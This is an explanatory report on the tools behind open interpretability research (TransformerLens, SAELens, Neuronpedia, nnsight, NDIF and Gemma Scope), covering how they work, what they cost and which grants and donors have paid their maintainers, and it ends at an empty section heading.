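# Who funds open interpretability tools and shared research infrastructure

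## What are the open interpretability tools, and what does it cost to provide them?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of arithmetic and ends with a probability for each possible next word. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of parameters in those layers, so even the people who built a model usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers record the numbers those layers produce, change some of them, and check what happens to the answer.

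Many of these researchers, especially outside the large AI companies, rely on the same few free tools. TransformerLens, SAELens and nnsight are code libraries. Neuronpedia is a website where people look up and test what others have found inside models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service that a team at Northeastern University in Boston develops, and Gemma Scope is a large set of trained weights that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Someone still has to pay to provide each tool, and the cost might be a few months of programming, years of bug fixes, one very large training run, or a graphics processor that has to stay switched on.

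### What researchers need from a model

Customers of ChatGPT or Claude send text and get text back, but they cannot see or change any step of the computation in between. NDIF's *The Fabric* calls this black-box access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model themselves. They can then read its activations, the numbers it computes at an internal point while processing an input. Researchers usually do this with a hook, a place in the code where they can read or change an activation during a run.

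*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the pattern that such experiments share. The researcher's code runs between two steps of the model and inspects or edits something, and then the model continues. The paper's example uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three particular neurons in one layer to a high value inverts the meaning of the output, so that the model produces, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines of code with the standard hooks of PyTorch, the general-purpose library on which most of these tools are built, and three with nnsight.

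Finding neurons like those is the hard part. According to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), there is evidence that a good share of a model's activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, but by default nobody knows which directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one attempt to find them, is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that a person can interpret each feature.

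### One experiment, from a small model to a large one

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model processes the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in". She picks Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters and 26 layers. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up a little over 5 GB, so it fits on one ordinary graphics card.

She loads the model with TransformerLens, which puts hooks throughout it, then runs the prompt once and stores the activations in a cache. The code for this and for most of what follows is in SAELens' *Usage Guide*. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the cache holds 2,304 numbers from the output of layer 12, which she can't interpret on their own.

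So she loads a Gemma Scope SAE through SAELens, a library for training and using such networks. Google DeepMind trained the one she needs on exactly this spot in exactly this model. Given an activation x, it computes, in slightly simplified notation,

f = σ(Ex + a)

x′ = Df + b

where E and D are matrices and a and b are lists of constants. The list f has 16,384 entries, about seven times as many as x, and nearly all of them come out as zero, because σ lets a value through only above a threshold that the network has learned for that entry. Each non-zero entry is an active feature, and the matching column of D is the direction it contributes. Add up the contributions and the result is x′, an approximation of the original activation. Training pushes down

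‖x − x′‖² + λ‖f‖₀

in which ‖f‖₀ simply counts the active features. The coefficient λ works like a price per feature: raise it, and the network uses fewer features and reproduces the activation less exactly. Lieberum and colleagues are frank that the field has no agreed measure of whether an SAE is any good. They also prefer the word "latent" for what an SAE learns, to keep it apart from the conceptual features that the model itself may or may not use.

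To find out what an active feature, such as feature 1000, might represent, a researcher can look at its dashboard on Neuronpedia, which hosts the Gemma Scope SAEs. The dashboard shows the texts that most activate the feature, the next words it makes more or less likely, and how often it fires. It also has a box where she can try her own text. Many dashboards include a short label, written by another language model that was shown the top examples and asked what they have in common. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label "investigations and explorations" for one feature of Gemma 2 2B, from a different set of trained weights. Neuronpedia built that feature's dashboard from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each. These labels are guesses, and Neuronpedia's team conceded in *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* that the most strongly activating examples can mislead.

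She can check the guess by switching the feature off. SAELens sets it to zero at layer 12 while the model runs, and she compares the probabilities for the next word with and without it. Because x′ never exactly equals x, putting the SAE's output into the model changes its behavior even before she edits anything. SAELens can add back the difference between x and x′, so that any remaining change comes from her edit.

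Researchers often don't check whether an interpretability result holds in a bigger model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring under 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much stronger open-weight models were available by then. That count is from 2024, and the share may have changed. They attribute the gap partly to engineering and hardware, and the memory requirements of large models support the hardware explanation. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB for its parameters alone at 16 bits each, which requires eleven 80 GB processors.

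With nnsight she writes the experiment in much the same way and adds `remote=True`. The library turns her code into an intervention graph, which records the operations she wants and where they attach to the model. It sends the graph to NDIF, which already has a copy of the model in memory. NDIF runs the model with her edits and returns only the values she marked for saving. In the developers' tests on models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters, the time to load a model on a researcher's own allocation grew almost in proportion to its size, while on NDIF it was negligible. Remote runs were faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

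Her SAE won't work on a Llama model, however, because it takes 2,304 numbers from one layer of one model, and a Llama model produces different numbers with different meanings. NDIF lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models it offers, but the largest Llama with an SAE on Neuronpedia's list is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, whose SAE was trained by the interpretability company Goodfire. On the 405B model she can still edit neurons directly or copy activations from one prompt's run into another's, but she can't repeat the feature test until someone trains an SAE for that model.

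### Four kinds of cost

Writing the code is a one-time cost for each tool or major rewrite, and it is mostly skilled labour. The nnsight team, for instance, had to wrap all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations so that code written for a laptop would also run remotely. Computing for this stage can cost almost nothing.

The code needs continual maintenance because new models arrive with new internal layouts, the libraries it depends on change, and users need help. TransformerLens, now in version 3, loads over 9,000 models from more than 50 architecture families. Its maintainers have deprecated the older way of loading a model, meaning that users should stop relying on it, but SAELens' guide still describes version 3 as a beta and recommends the older method for Gemma 2. Someone will have to reconcile the two, and do so again after the next change. Even a modest extension creates more of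 this work. TransformerLens has experimental support for Mamba, a family of non-transformer models, but its main benchmark suite does not cover them. The maintainers say they will return to the problem if a user asks or if related models become a priority.

Training artefacts takes a lot of computing, and it has to be done once for each model. The main release of Gemma Scope, for example, has more than 400 SAEs (over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity), each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues put the total at over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, the middle-sized model in the series.

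The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which the company compares to roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single point in a single layer fill about 100 tebibytes. The team kept the data because storing it for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing it once. A university group could train one of the smaller SAEs but not the full suite, and Lieberum and colleagues give the high cost as the reason research outside industry had stayed limited.

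Trained weights remain usable, but the model they describe becomes outdated. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* covers Gemma 3, and David Chanin, who maintains SAELens, has already contributed SAEs for Gemma 4 to Neuronpedia. The training cost therefore recurs with each generation of models, and each time someone has to decide whether to pay it.

Running servers costs money by the hour. A model that NDIF keeps loaded occupies processors even when nobody is using it, and serving more users takes more processors. NDIF gets its capacity from Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Neuronpedia keeps graphics processors (GPUs) for live tests and for steering, in which a user strengthens or weakens a feature and sees how the model's text changes. It also stores over five terabytes of data about models. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* offers visitors free tools "with no setup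 and no GPU", which is possible only because the site rents or borrows the GPUs for them.

The tools differ as much in who runs and funds them as in what they cost. Decode Research operates Neuronpedia. Its fiscal sponsor is Ashgro Inc., a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a project that is not itself a charity. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) also states that the site has no method or plans for making money.

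| Tool | What it does | Who runs it | Main kind of payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Library for caching and editing activations | Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson; Neel Nanda created it | No funder named on its project page; it began as its creator's own work |
| SAELens | Library for training, loading and applying SAEs | David Chanin and other contributors, under Decode Research | Contributors' own time and donors |
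| Neuronpedia | Website with feature dashboards, live tests and steering | Decode Research | Donors, with Anthropic also among the supporters |
| nnsight | Library for experiments that run locally or remotely | The NDIF team at Northeastern University | US government |
| NDIF | Shared service that runs experiments on large models | Northeastern University, on machines in Illinois | US government |
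| Gemma Scope | Trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models | Google DeepMind trained and released it | The company itself |

### Which of these are public goods?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not leave less of it for others and it is hard to stop people from using it. Being free of charge or good for the public does not by itself make something a public good.

The code meets both criteria. People can install SAELens without leaving less of it for others, and its MIT licence lets anyone copy and change it, so its developers could not take back the published version. Gemma Scope's weights also meet both, since Google released them under a licence that requires little more than credit. One training run can therefore serve everyone. A team at Fudan University made this argument in *Llama Scope*, releasing its SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B partly so that others would not have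 to train the same ones again.

The models that researchers study with these tools are slightly different. Google releases Gemma 2 under a custom licence, and researchers need an access token from Hugging Face, the company that distributes the files, to load Gemma or Llama through TransformerLens. Copying a model's weights doesn't leave less for anyone else, but the owner can refuse access, at least until copies circulate. Economists usually call this kind of good a club good.

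Server time meets neither condition. While a processor runs one person's experiment, it is not available for another's, and the service slows as more people use it. Neuronpedia stores the results of certain searches and steering runs so that it can show them again without using a GPU. A fresh run would add about ten seconds, and "much longer if our GPUs are occupied". The original run uses scarce GPU time, but any number of people can then read the stored result.

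Operators can also keep people out by withholding access keys. NDIF's software is available worldwide, but according to *The Fabric*, the computing funded by the US National Science Foundation is for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. It is unclear how strictly this restriction is applied, because NDIF's *Get Started* describes the hosted models as open for public use, with a free key on registration.

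On NDIF, many users share one loaded copy of a model, so they compete for computing time but not for the memory that holds the model. By contrast, Anthropic's internal tool Garcon, which inspired TransformerLens, needs a separate copy for each user, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out.

Maintainers' hours, like server time, are used up. When a maintainer spends an afternoon answering one user's question, that time isn't available to anyone else, whereas a bug fix is a public good once it is published.

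### Why the theory predicts too little

A fix to a shared library is worth making if its total benefit to all users exceeds the work it takes, but a user acting alone will make it only if their own benefit exceeds that work. Suppose a fix takes 20 days and would save each of 100 research groups three days. Together the groups would save 300 days, but no single group would spend 20 days to save three, and each has a reason to wait in case another group makes the fix. The same reasoning applies to a set of SAEs, which takes far more resources to produce.

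Selling the tools is a difficult way to fund them, because under an open licence the first buyer can give copies away. A closed licence would bring in money, but any price would exclude some students and small groups, even though serving them would cost nothing.

The argument for giving away server access is weaker than people sometimes assume, because operators can charge for GPU time, as companies do every day, and a price would shorten the queue. One possible reason to provide it free is that published findings about how models work are a public good, so researchers will buy too few of the inputs. Another is that keeping a huge model loaded has a fixed cost, and a single lab running occasional experiments would waste most of that money. NDIF relies on the second reason when it describes the necessary computing as "not practical at institutional scale", and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues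 compare their service to the instruments and facilities that scientists in other fields pool their money to build.

The prediction is that there will be some provision, but too little, and the usual exceptions all appear among these tools. Some people build a public good because their own benefit from using it, b, exceeds the cost of building it, c. Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team, tried independent research and became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". But tools built for their makers' own use are not always released. Anthropic built Garcon for its own researchers and kept it in-house.

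Reputation is a second motive. NDIF's team asks users to cite its paper and report their own publications, partly because evidence of impact helps the project continue. Recruitment also matters, since a company may later want to hire newcomers who learned the field on its models and tools. How much either motive leads companies to publish their work has to be judged from their own releases.

All of these motives give people more reason to build a tool than to maintain it. A researcher's own need for the tool ends when the project does, and credit goes mostly to whoever released it. The recommended citation on TransformerLens' project page lists Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, but not Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson, who maintain the library now.

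## Who has paid for TransformerLens and kept it working?

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, which was released in 2022, and Joseph Bloom maintained it before Bryce Meyer became primary maintainer in April 2024. Jonah Larson took over from Meyer in February 2026. Donors paid for some of these developers' time, mostly through grants to individuals for research or for tools in general. Two donors have publicly said they funded work on TransformerLens itself, but neither stated the amount.

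### From Nanda to Meyer

Nanda was working independently when he wrote the library. The host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as a researcher who was also producing resources to help build the field. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, recommended a grant of $70,000 to support his research. The grant description doesn't mention TransformerLens, but the money probably helped pay for the library, since Nanda built it to do this kind of research. There is no public account of how he divided his time.

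Bloom, the library's other credited author, also had a research grant. In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $50,000 for six months to study decision transformers, models that choose actions in a simulated environment. The fund is charitable and makes mostly small grants to individuals, many of them new to AI safety. According to its report on that period, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the manager who assessed Bloom liked his early results and thought he might look for a job as a research engineer without the grant. The assessment does not discuss the library, but Bloom's project used it, and the TransformerLens project page links to his code as an example.

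At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience and no research background, to take over as maintainer. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he started part time in early April and found a queue of code from volunteers, much of which had waited a long time for a reply. He and the contributors cleared it within a month, merging about 30 changes from around 20 people.

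Other neglect took longer to fix, and many reported problems were still open. Updates within version 1 had sometimes broken users' code, so a project that worked with version 1.0 could fail with 1.17. Meyer decided that tracing every such change was not worth the time. He numbered the next release 2.0 and promised that code written for it would keep working until version 3.

Meyer hoped to work on TransformerLens full time for at least a year, but he didn't say who would pay him. In the second quarter of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had awarded him $50,000, six months' salary, to build open-source tools for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computation. That was about a year before he took over TransformerLens, so the stipend had run out by then unless he started the funded work very late.

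The grant's recorded date is a little odd. Meyer wrote in spring 2024 that he had become involved in AI safety mainly over the previous nine months, which would mean he started after the grant. Bergal and colleagues do not name him among the grantees up to 30 April 2023, although some grantees asked to be left out of the report. The grant may date from May or June, or the recorded quarter may be wrong.

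The fund often aimed to pay about 70% of what a grantee would earn in industry. If it did so for Meyer, it estimated Meyer's industry salary at around $143,000 a year. Its stipends came without health insurance or an office. The fund was short of money that summer. In early July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. About 45% of its 2022 funding came from Open Philanthropy, so the foundation that supported Nanda probably funded part of Meyer's stipend too.

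The outlook for a second stipend was mixed. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on the period ending just before Meyer took over, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced that they would be mildly to moderately stricter about mechanistic interpretability grants, because other funders and employers were neglecting the field less. Their reasoning applies better to research than to maintenance, because more researchers in the field means more users for a shared library but doesn't add anyone to maintain it.

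The managers also sometimes disagreed about funding infrastructure. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other digital services for the AI safety community. One manager strongly supported the grant and two others were not convinced, so they put it to a vote, and it passed. Oliver Habryka, a manager who favoured it, argued that good infrastructure work often consists of diffuse help that is hard to point to. Much of Meyer's work was diffuse help of this kind.

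### Why each new model took so much work

Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding models the library's biggest pain point. Versions 1 and 2 used the library's own general-purpose transformer instead of running models in the form their developers had released. Someone had to fit every new architecture into that transformer. Larson calls the approach "a beautiful design in theory", because interpretability code written once worked on every supported model.

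To add a model, a contributor had to work out where its design differed from the library's transformer, write code for whatever was missing and move the trained parameters into the library's layout. The contributor then ran the same text through the TransformerLens version and the Hugging Face original, and compared the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. A mistake could leave a model that ran without crashing but computed slightly different numbers from the model the researcher thought she was studying.

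Some of the differences were deliberate, which made checking harder. In a model like GPT-2, a normalisation layer rescales an activation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. Call the rescaled activation x̂ and the two lists of learned numbers g and b. If the next step applies weights W and constants c, then

W(g ⊙ x̂ + b) + c = (W diag(g)) x̂ + (Wb + c)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal. By default, the older versions stored the two brackets on the right as the new weights and constants. This makes the weights easier to analyse and gives the same result. The library also shifted all the logits by a common amount, which has no effect on the probabilities. But anyone who compared the raw numbers with Hugging Face's would find that they didn't match, and had to know which mismatches were harmless.

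*nnterp* (2025), a paper on another standard interface, built on nnsight, likewise reports that reimplementing models requires manual work for each architecture and may introduce subtle differences from the original. Reimplementation also rules out optimisations made for one particular architecture.

Meyer had identified much of this in his first month, after talking to about a dozen users. Many people didn't know how to add a model, and missing models were among the most common complaints. He wanted every submission to include a table showing that its logits matched, but thought this was too much to ask of volunteers without a tool to produce it. Routine testing was also difficult because the smallest Llama model then had 7 billion parameters. He considered testing on a miniature version with random weights, which could show that the code ran consistently but not that it reproduced the real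 model.

He also listed three possible solutions. The library could wrap models from Hugging Face, let people publish support for a model as a separate plugin, or share more code between architectures. He thought it very likely that none of these was the right solution, but the first became TransformerBridge.

### The appeal of July 2025

By July 2025 Meyer had a proof of concept for the bridge and needed money to finish it. He applied on Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund. He asked for $10,000 for his first two months of work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal was $30,000, enough for him to manage the library for the rest of 2025. His pay for the first two months would be equivalent to $60,000 a year, compared with $100,000 a year for the 2023 stipend, though he didn't specify in the appeal how many hours he would work.

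Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote that he had suggested the application and had "funded this for two months". Going by the budget, he probably gave $10,000 or $13,000. He is also a regrantor on Manifund, where donors give him money to distribute to projects he chooses. If he used that money, Meyer was paid by those donors rather than by Nanda himself.

His reasons were that open-source tools speed up work outside big organisations, that TransformerLens was popular, and that he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to solve. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library, though he had not been involved for a while, and because several of his own projects would benefit from the new version. He said he would not gain financially.

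The other supporters were close to the library too. Callum McDougall wrote that it had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a training programme that uses it to teach interpretability, and that running such a library well is "a neglected and difficult task". Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali noted that hundreds of public projects depended on it and that Meyer answered questions on Slack as a volunteer. He thought Meyer was the best owner to keep the library stable. Austin Chen added a small donation after reading Ali's comment.

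The case for funding came from people who used or had built the tool, and none of them estimated how much research time it would save. Other evidence supports their main point, though. Users had complained to Meyer about missing models more than a year earlier, and *nnterp*, which presents a competing tool, describes the same weakness.

In a later update, Meyer reported that a beta was out and covered 90% of what people used version 2 for. He wrote that full-time development "has been funded through the end of the year" but did not name a funder. The year is most likely 2025, because the appeal was meant to cover the rest of 2025 and Meyer had stepped back by the following February. The money may have come from the appeal, if it reached its full goal, or from another donor.

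### Wrapping the original model

Larson released version 3.0 on 17 April 2026, about nine months after the appeal. Its main change is that TransformerBridge keeps the original model and builds the research interface around it.

When a researcher asks for a model, the library loads Hugging Face's implementation with the published weights unchanged. It then selects an adapter, the code that records where that architecture keeps its standard parts, such as the embedding (which turns tokens into lists of numbers), the attention layers and the repeated blocks. The library uses this map to attach hooks to those parts under the same names for every architecture.

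In Hugging Face's code, the first block is named `transformer.h.0` in GPT-2 and `model.layers.0` in Llama. The adapters map both names to `blocks.0`, so a researcher can use `blocks.0.hook_in` to get the activation that enters the first block of either model. She can still store or change it, but Hugging Face's original code now does the arithmetic. To support a new architecture, a contributor writes the map and runs tests that compare the outputs with Hugging Face's, but doesn't have to reimplement the transformer.

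Model coverage roughly doubled between versions 2.0 and 3.0, from about two dozen model families to 48 architectures by Larson's count. The bridge accounts for only part of that increase, because contributors had kept adding models to version 2 during the two years in between. The number of individual models grew much more, probably because one adapter can serve every Hugging Face model with the same architecture. Meyer put the number at 200 for version 2 and almost 5,000 for the beta, and version 3.0 supports 9,000. A supported model has not necessarily been verified. Meyer called support in the beta "hypothetical", and Larson's compatibility list shows separately which models have passed end-to-end verification.

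The bridge also left Larson with a lot to maintain. Version 3 keeps the old loading method and hook names so that existing projects still run, and he notes that the duplicate names have a "real maintenance cost". The new loader doesn't alter the weights by default, so researchers who want the same internal numbers as before must turn on a compatibility mode. At release, the loader also lacked the old options for splitting a model across several processors, which matter most for large models.

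Changes to Hugging Face's code can break the tools built on it. *nnterp*, which also works with the original models, caught such a bug on the day version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library was released. TransformerLens now needs someone to watch for these bugs too.

### The handover to Larson

Larson is a software engineer with ten years' experience who had worked with Meyer on several earlier projects. Meyer introduced him to the library. Larson followed the work on version 3 from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Larson doesn't say why Meyer needed to step back, and he names nobody who pays for Larson's work, so he may have a private funder or be working unpaid.

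| When | Who paid | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During Nanda's independent research | Open Philanthropy | Nanda | $70,000 | Interpretability research |
| February 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Bloom | $50,000 | Six months' research on decision transformers |
| Second quarter of 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Meyer | $50,000 | Six months' work on open-source interpretability tools |
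| July 2025 | Nanda, with a small donation from Chen, on Manifund | Meyer, possibly also Fabian | Not public; the appeal sought $13,000 | Two months' work on TransformerBridge |
| Probably to the end of 2025 | Not public | Meyer | Not public | Full-time development of TransformerLens |
| Since February 2026 | Not public, if anyone | Larson | Not public | Maintaining TransformerLens |

The handover from Meyer to Larson went smoothly. Larson worked with Meyer for several months before taking over, and released version 3 about two months afterward. He credits Meyer with designing that version and helping to finish it.

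But the library depended on personal contacts to get there. Bloom recruited Meyer in a conversation, and Meyer's successor was a former colleague. No organisation appears to have had the job of hiring a replacement, or money set aside to pay one. Ali had recommended the 2025 appeal largely on Meyer's personal record, and about seven months later Meyer was no longer in charge. Donors who fund a named maintainer get his work and whatever knowledge he passes on, but they have to start again when he leaves.

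In early 2024, when nobody had enough time to maintain TransformerLens, volunteers kept sending code, but much of it sat waiting because reviewing it takes someone who understands the whole library. The bridge should reduce that dependence. Larson plans to document adapters well enough that contributors can write them without knowing the bridge's internals, and he is developing a tool that drafts them with Claude. Someone will still have to review the results, and in April 2026 his first task for May was to work through the contributions already waiting.

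## Who pays for Neuronpedia and SAELens?

Decode Research runs both Neuronpedia and SAELens, mostly on donations. The four payments since 2023 whose amounts are public total $167,300. In early 2024 Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, wanted $250,000 to run the site for a year. The rest of the money probably came from grants of undisclosed size, and for a while it came from Lin himself.

### From a game to a research site

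Lin is a former Apple engineer, and unlike Nanda he had no research that needed the tool. He launched Neuronpedia in summer 2023 as a game with pixel-art characters, leaderboards and an item shop. According to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, the game used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and from Nanda's earlier collection, Neuroscope. Players looked at the texts that most activated a neuron in GPT-2 Small, a tiny OpenAI model, and wrote an explanation. A language model then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation, and closer predictions earned higher scores. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

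Austin Chen of Manifund made the first donation, $2,500 from his regranting budget, after seeing a working version. He estimated that three or four weeks of engineering at that quality would cost $10,000 to $20,000. Chen admired the website but had little idea whether it would help AI safety. When another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, asked why the model couldn't write the explanations itself, Lin replied that the ones it wrote weren't great.

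Lin also won $25,000 from a funder that a commenter called "EV". This was presumably Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds. The grant apparently lasted three months, and Lin spent his own money on servers and other bills. It's unclear which fund paid. The *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* list no grant to Lin or Neuronpedia between May and October 2023, though some grantees asked the fund not to publish theirs. (The same list dates Bryce Meyer's $50,000 stipend to August 2023, so the earlier quarter in the grant record is probably wrong.)

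By 9 February 2024 the grants had run out and Lin was paying for everything. He had also started working with Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small. Together they put about 295,000 feature dashboards on the site. With Bloom's guidance, Lin dropped the game and rebuilt Neuronpedia for researchers. In March it began offering an API, which lets other programs use the site's functions.

The early donors therefore paid for a crowdsourcing project that lasted less than a year. Language models now write the labels, much as Makiievskyi had suggested. But Lin reused the infrastructure, and he said that it and what he had learned made the change of direction much faster. Chen later called the donation one of his "most prescient".

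Lin's 2024 appeal on Manifund gives the most detailed public budget for Neuronpedia. He budgeted $90,000 for taxes, plus monthly costs of $5,000 to $7,000 for living expenses, $3,000 for contractors, and $3,000 to $5,000 for servers and databases. Computing made up less than a quarter of the total. Most of the rest was to support Lin himself, who was working over 70 hours a week and did all the programming, design, repairs and fundraising. He considered $250,000 close to the minimum and thought $500,000 would be better.

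Computing was cheap because GPT-2 Small could more or less run without a graphics processor. Lin warned that costs would rise very quickly with larger models, and the site now serves models with tens of billions of parameters. Its computing bill has probably grown a lot since he wrote the budget.

Lin had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants a few days earlier. He later reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had approved his application, but did not give the amount. He did not report a grant from OpenAI. He has thanked its Superalignment team, but that may only be for the data and code.

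### How SAELens joined Neuronpedia

SAELens began as Bloom's own research code. He had moved from decision transformers to SAEs, and he wrote on Manifund that he built a training library while Nanda supervised him at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Donors were paying for his research at the time, and the library seems to have been a by-product of that research.

Researchers can use it to load an SAE that someone else has trained or to train their own. SAELens also has to keep up with new kinds of SAE, several of which Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, added to its list:

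- A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller SAEs nested inside it. The first few thousand features must reproduce the activation reasonably well without the rest, which encourages the network to learn broad features before specialised ones.
- A matching pursuit SAE picks features one at a time. After each choice it subtracts that feature's contribution and looks for the feature that best explains what remains.
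- A toy SAE learns from synthetic data. The researcher builds the data from known features, so she can check whether the SAE finds them, which she can't do with a real language model.

Bloom's work with Lin grew into Decode Research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Bloom as a member. *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, a Manifund appeal for money to add Google's Gemma Scope SAEs to Neuronpedia, lists the team as Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin.

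Tigges later left. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda called Tigges the main person at Decode with a research background, which suggests that Bloom was no longer closely involved either. Nanda admired David Chanin's work on the failures of SAEs, so he asked him to apply for a grant and funded the whole request.

The amount was $6,800, according to Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, a record of his donations there. Nanda gave it some time after July 2025, when he gave Meyer $13,000 for TransformerLens. At the monthly rate Meyer had asked for, $6,800 would pay a maintainer for about six weeks. Chanin has worked on SAELens for much longer than that, so he must have had other income or done part of the work unpaid.

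The published lists of maintainers are a poor guide to who does the work. SAE Lens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists Bloom and Chanin, and a December 2025 copy of the SAE Lens project page also lists Tigges and Anthony Duong, although Tigges had left Decode by then. In January 2026 Chanin and colleagues named only Chanin as actively developing the library. This change was easier than Meyer's departure from TransformerLens because Decode was still there to receive money and run the related website. But Nanda says that he, rather than Decode, again asked the new person to apply for funding.

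### The largest known grant

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, makes many of his AI safety donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its 2024 round, twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and software used those estimates to divide Tallinn's money. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $133,000 for Decode in general support, which Decode could spend on salaries, servers or other needs.

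The six evaluators in the main track accounted for $86,000 of this. The other $47,000 came from an average of all twelve evaluators' estimates, and the fund treated that average as one more evaluator. Two specialised tracks, on freedom and fairness, recommended nothing for Decode. Decode's total was 0.7% of the $19.01 million the fund recommended in the round.

The "($20,000)" next to the $133,000 is most likely the part of the grant that Decode received early. Decode was then due another $113,000, for a total of $133,000 rather than $153,000. A footnote describes the bracketed figures as additional money, paid when an organisation's early "Speculation Grant" was larger than its final recommendation. This can't be right for Decode, since $20,000 is much less than $133,000. The bracketed figures for all organisations also add up to about $4.8 million, which matches the total the fund paid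 in early grants, while the true excess was only $0.85 million.

The fund warned that some recommended grants might never go through. Lin thanked the fund in March 2025, so Decode had probably received at least part of the money by then.

### Three supporters without amounts

AISTOF is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors so that it can respond quickly. Lin thanked it in March 2025, so its support for Neuronpedia had started by then, but the amount and exact date are not public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists the fund as a partner in a £27 million programme of alignment research.

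Lin's list of March 2025 doesn't include Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, but Neuronpedia's homepage lists both as supporters in October 2026, so their support probably began between those dates. The homepage uses Open Philanthropy's old name, so that grant may date from before the foundation became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, though Lin may just not have updated the name.

Neuronpedia's homepage doesn't reliably show who gave cash. It lists Decode as a supporter, although Decode runs the site, and omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest funder whose contribution is known, unless "and others" covers it. Anthropic could have given money, staff time or credits for using its models. Credits would save Decode a significant amount of money, because Neuronpedia has used both Claude and OpenAI's models to write feature labels.

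In June 2025, Anthropic and Neuronpedia announced their first collaboration, on Circuit Tracer, which draws a graph of the steps a model takes towards its next word. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed Circuit Tracer as Anthropic Fellows.

Outside funders, in turn, have helped Anthropic pay to improve its circuit-tracer library. In January 2026 Chanin and colleagues credited a new version, which works with many more models, to Hanna, Chanin and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman of NDIF. Donors support Chanin's organisation, and the US government supports Fiotto-Kaufman's.

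| When | Payer | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Austin Chen's regranting budget on Manifund | $2,500 | The game, after Lin had built it |
| 2023 | Probably a fund within Effective Ventures | $25,000 | Short-term support for Neuronpedia |
| After February 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | Not public | Neuronpedia |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $133,000 recommended | General support for Decode |
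| By March 2025 | AISTOF | Not public | Neuronpedia |
| Probably after March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Not public | Neuronpedia |
| Probably after March 2025 | Anthropic | Not public, and perhaps not cash | Neuronpedia |
| Second half of 2025 | Nanda, on Manifund | $6,800 | SAELens and other Decode projects |

Two of these payments, Tallinn's and Nanda's, came after Lin ran out of money in February 2024. They total $139,800, enough for less than seven months on his 2024 budget. The site has kept running for more than two and a half years since that February.

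### What Ashgro does

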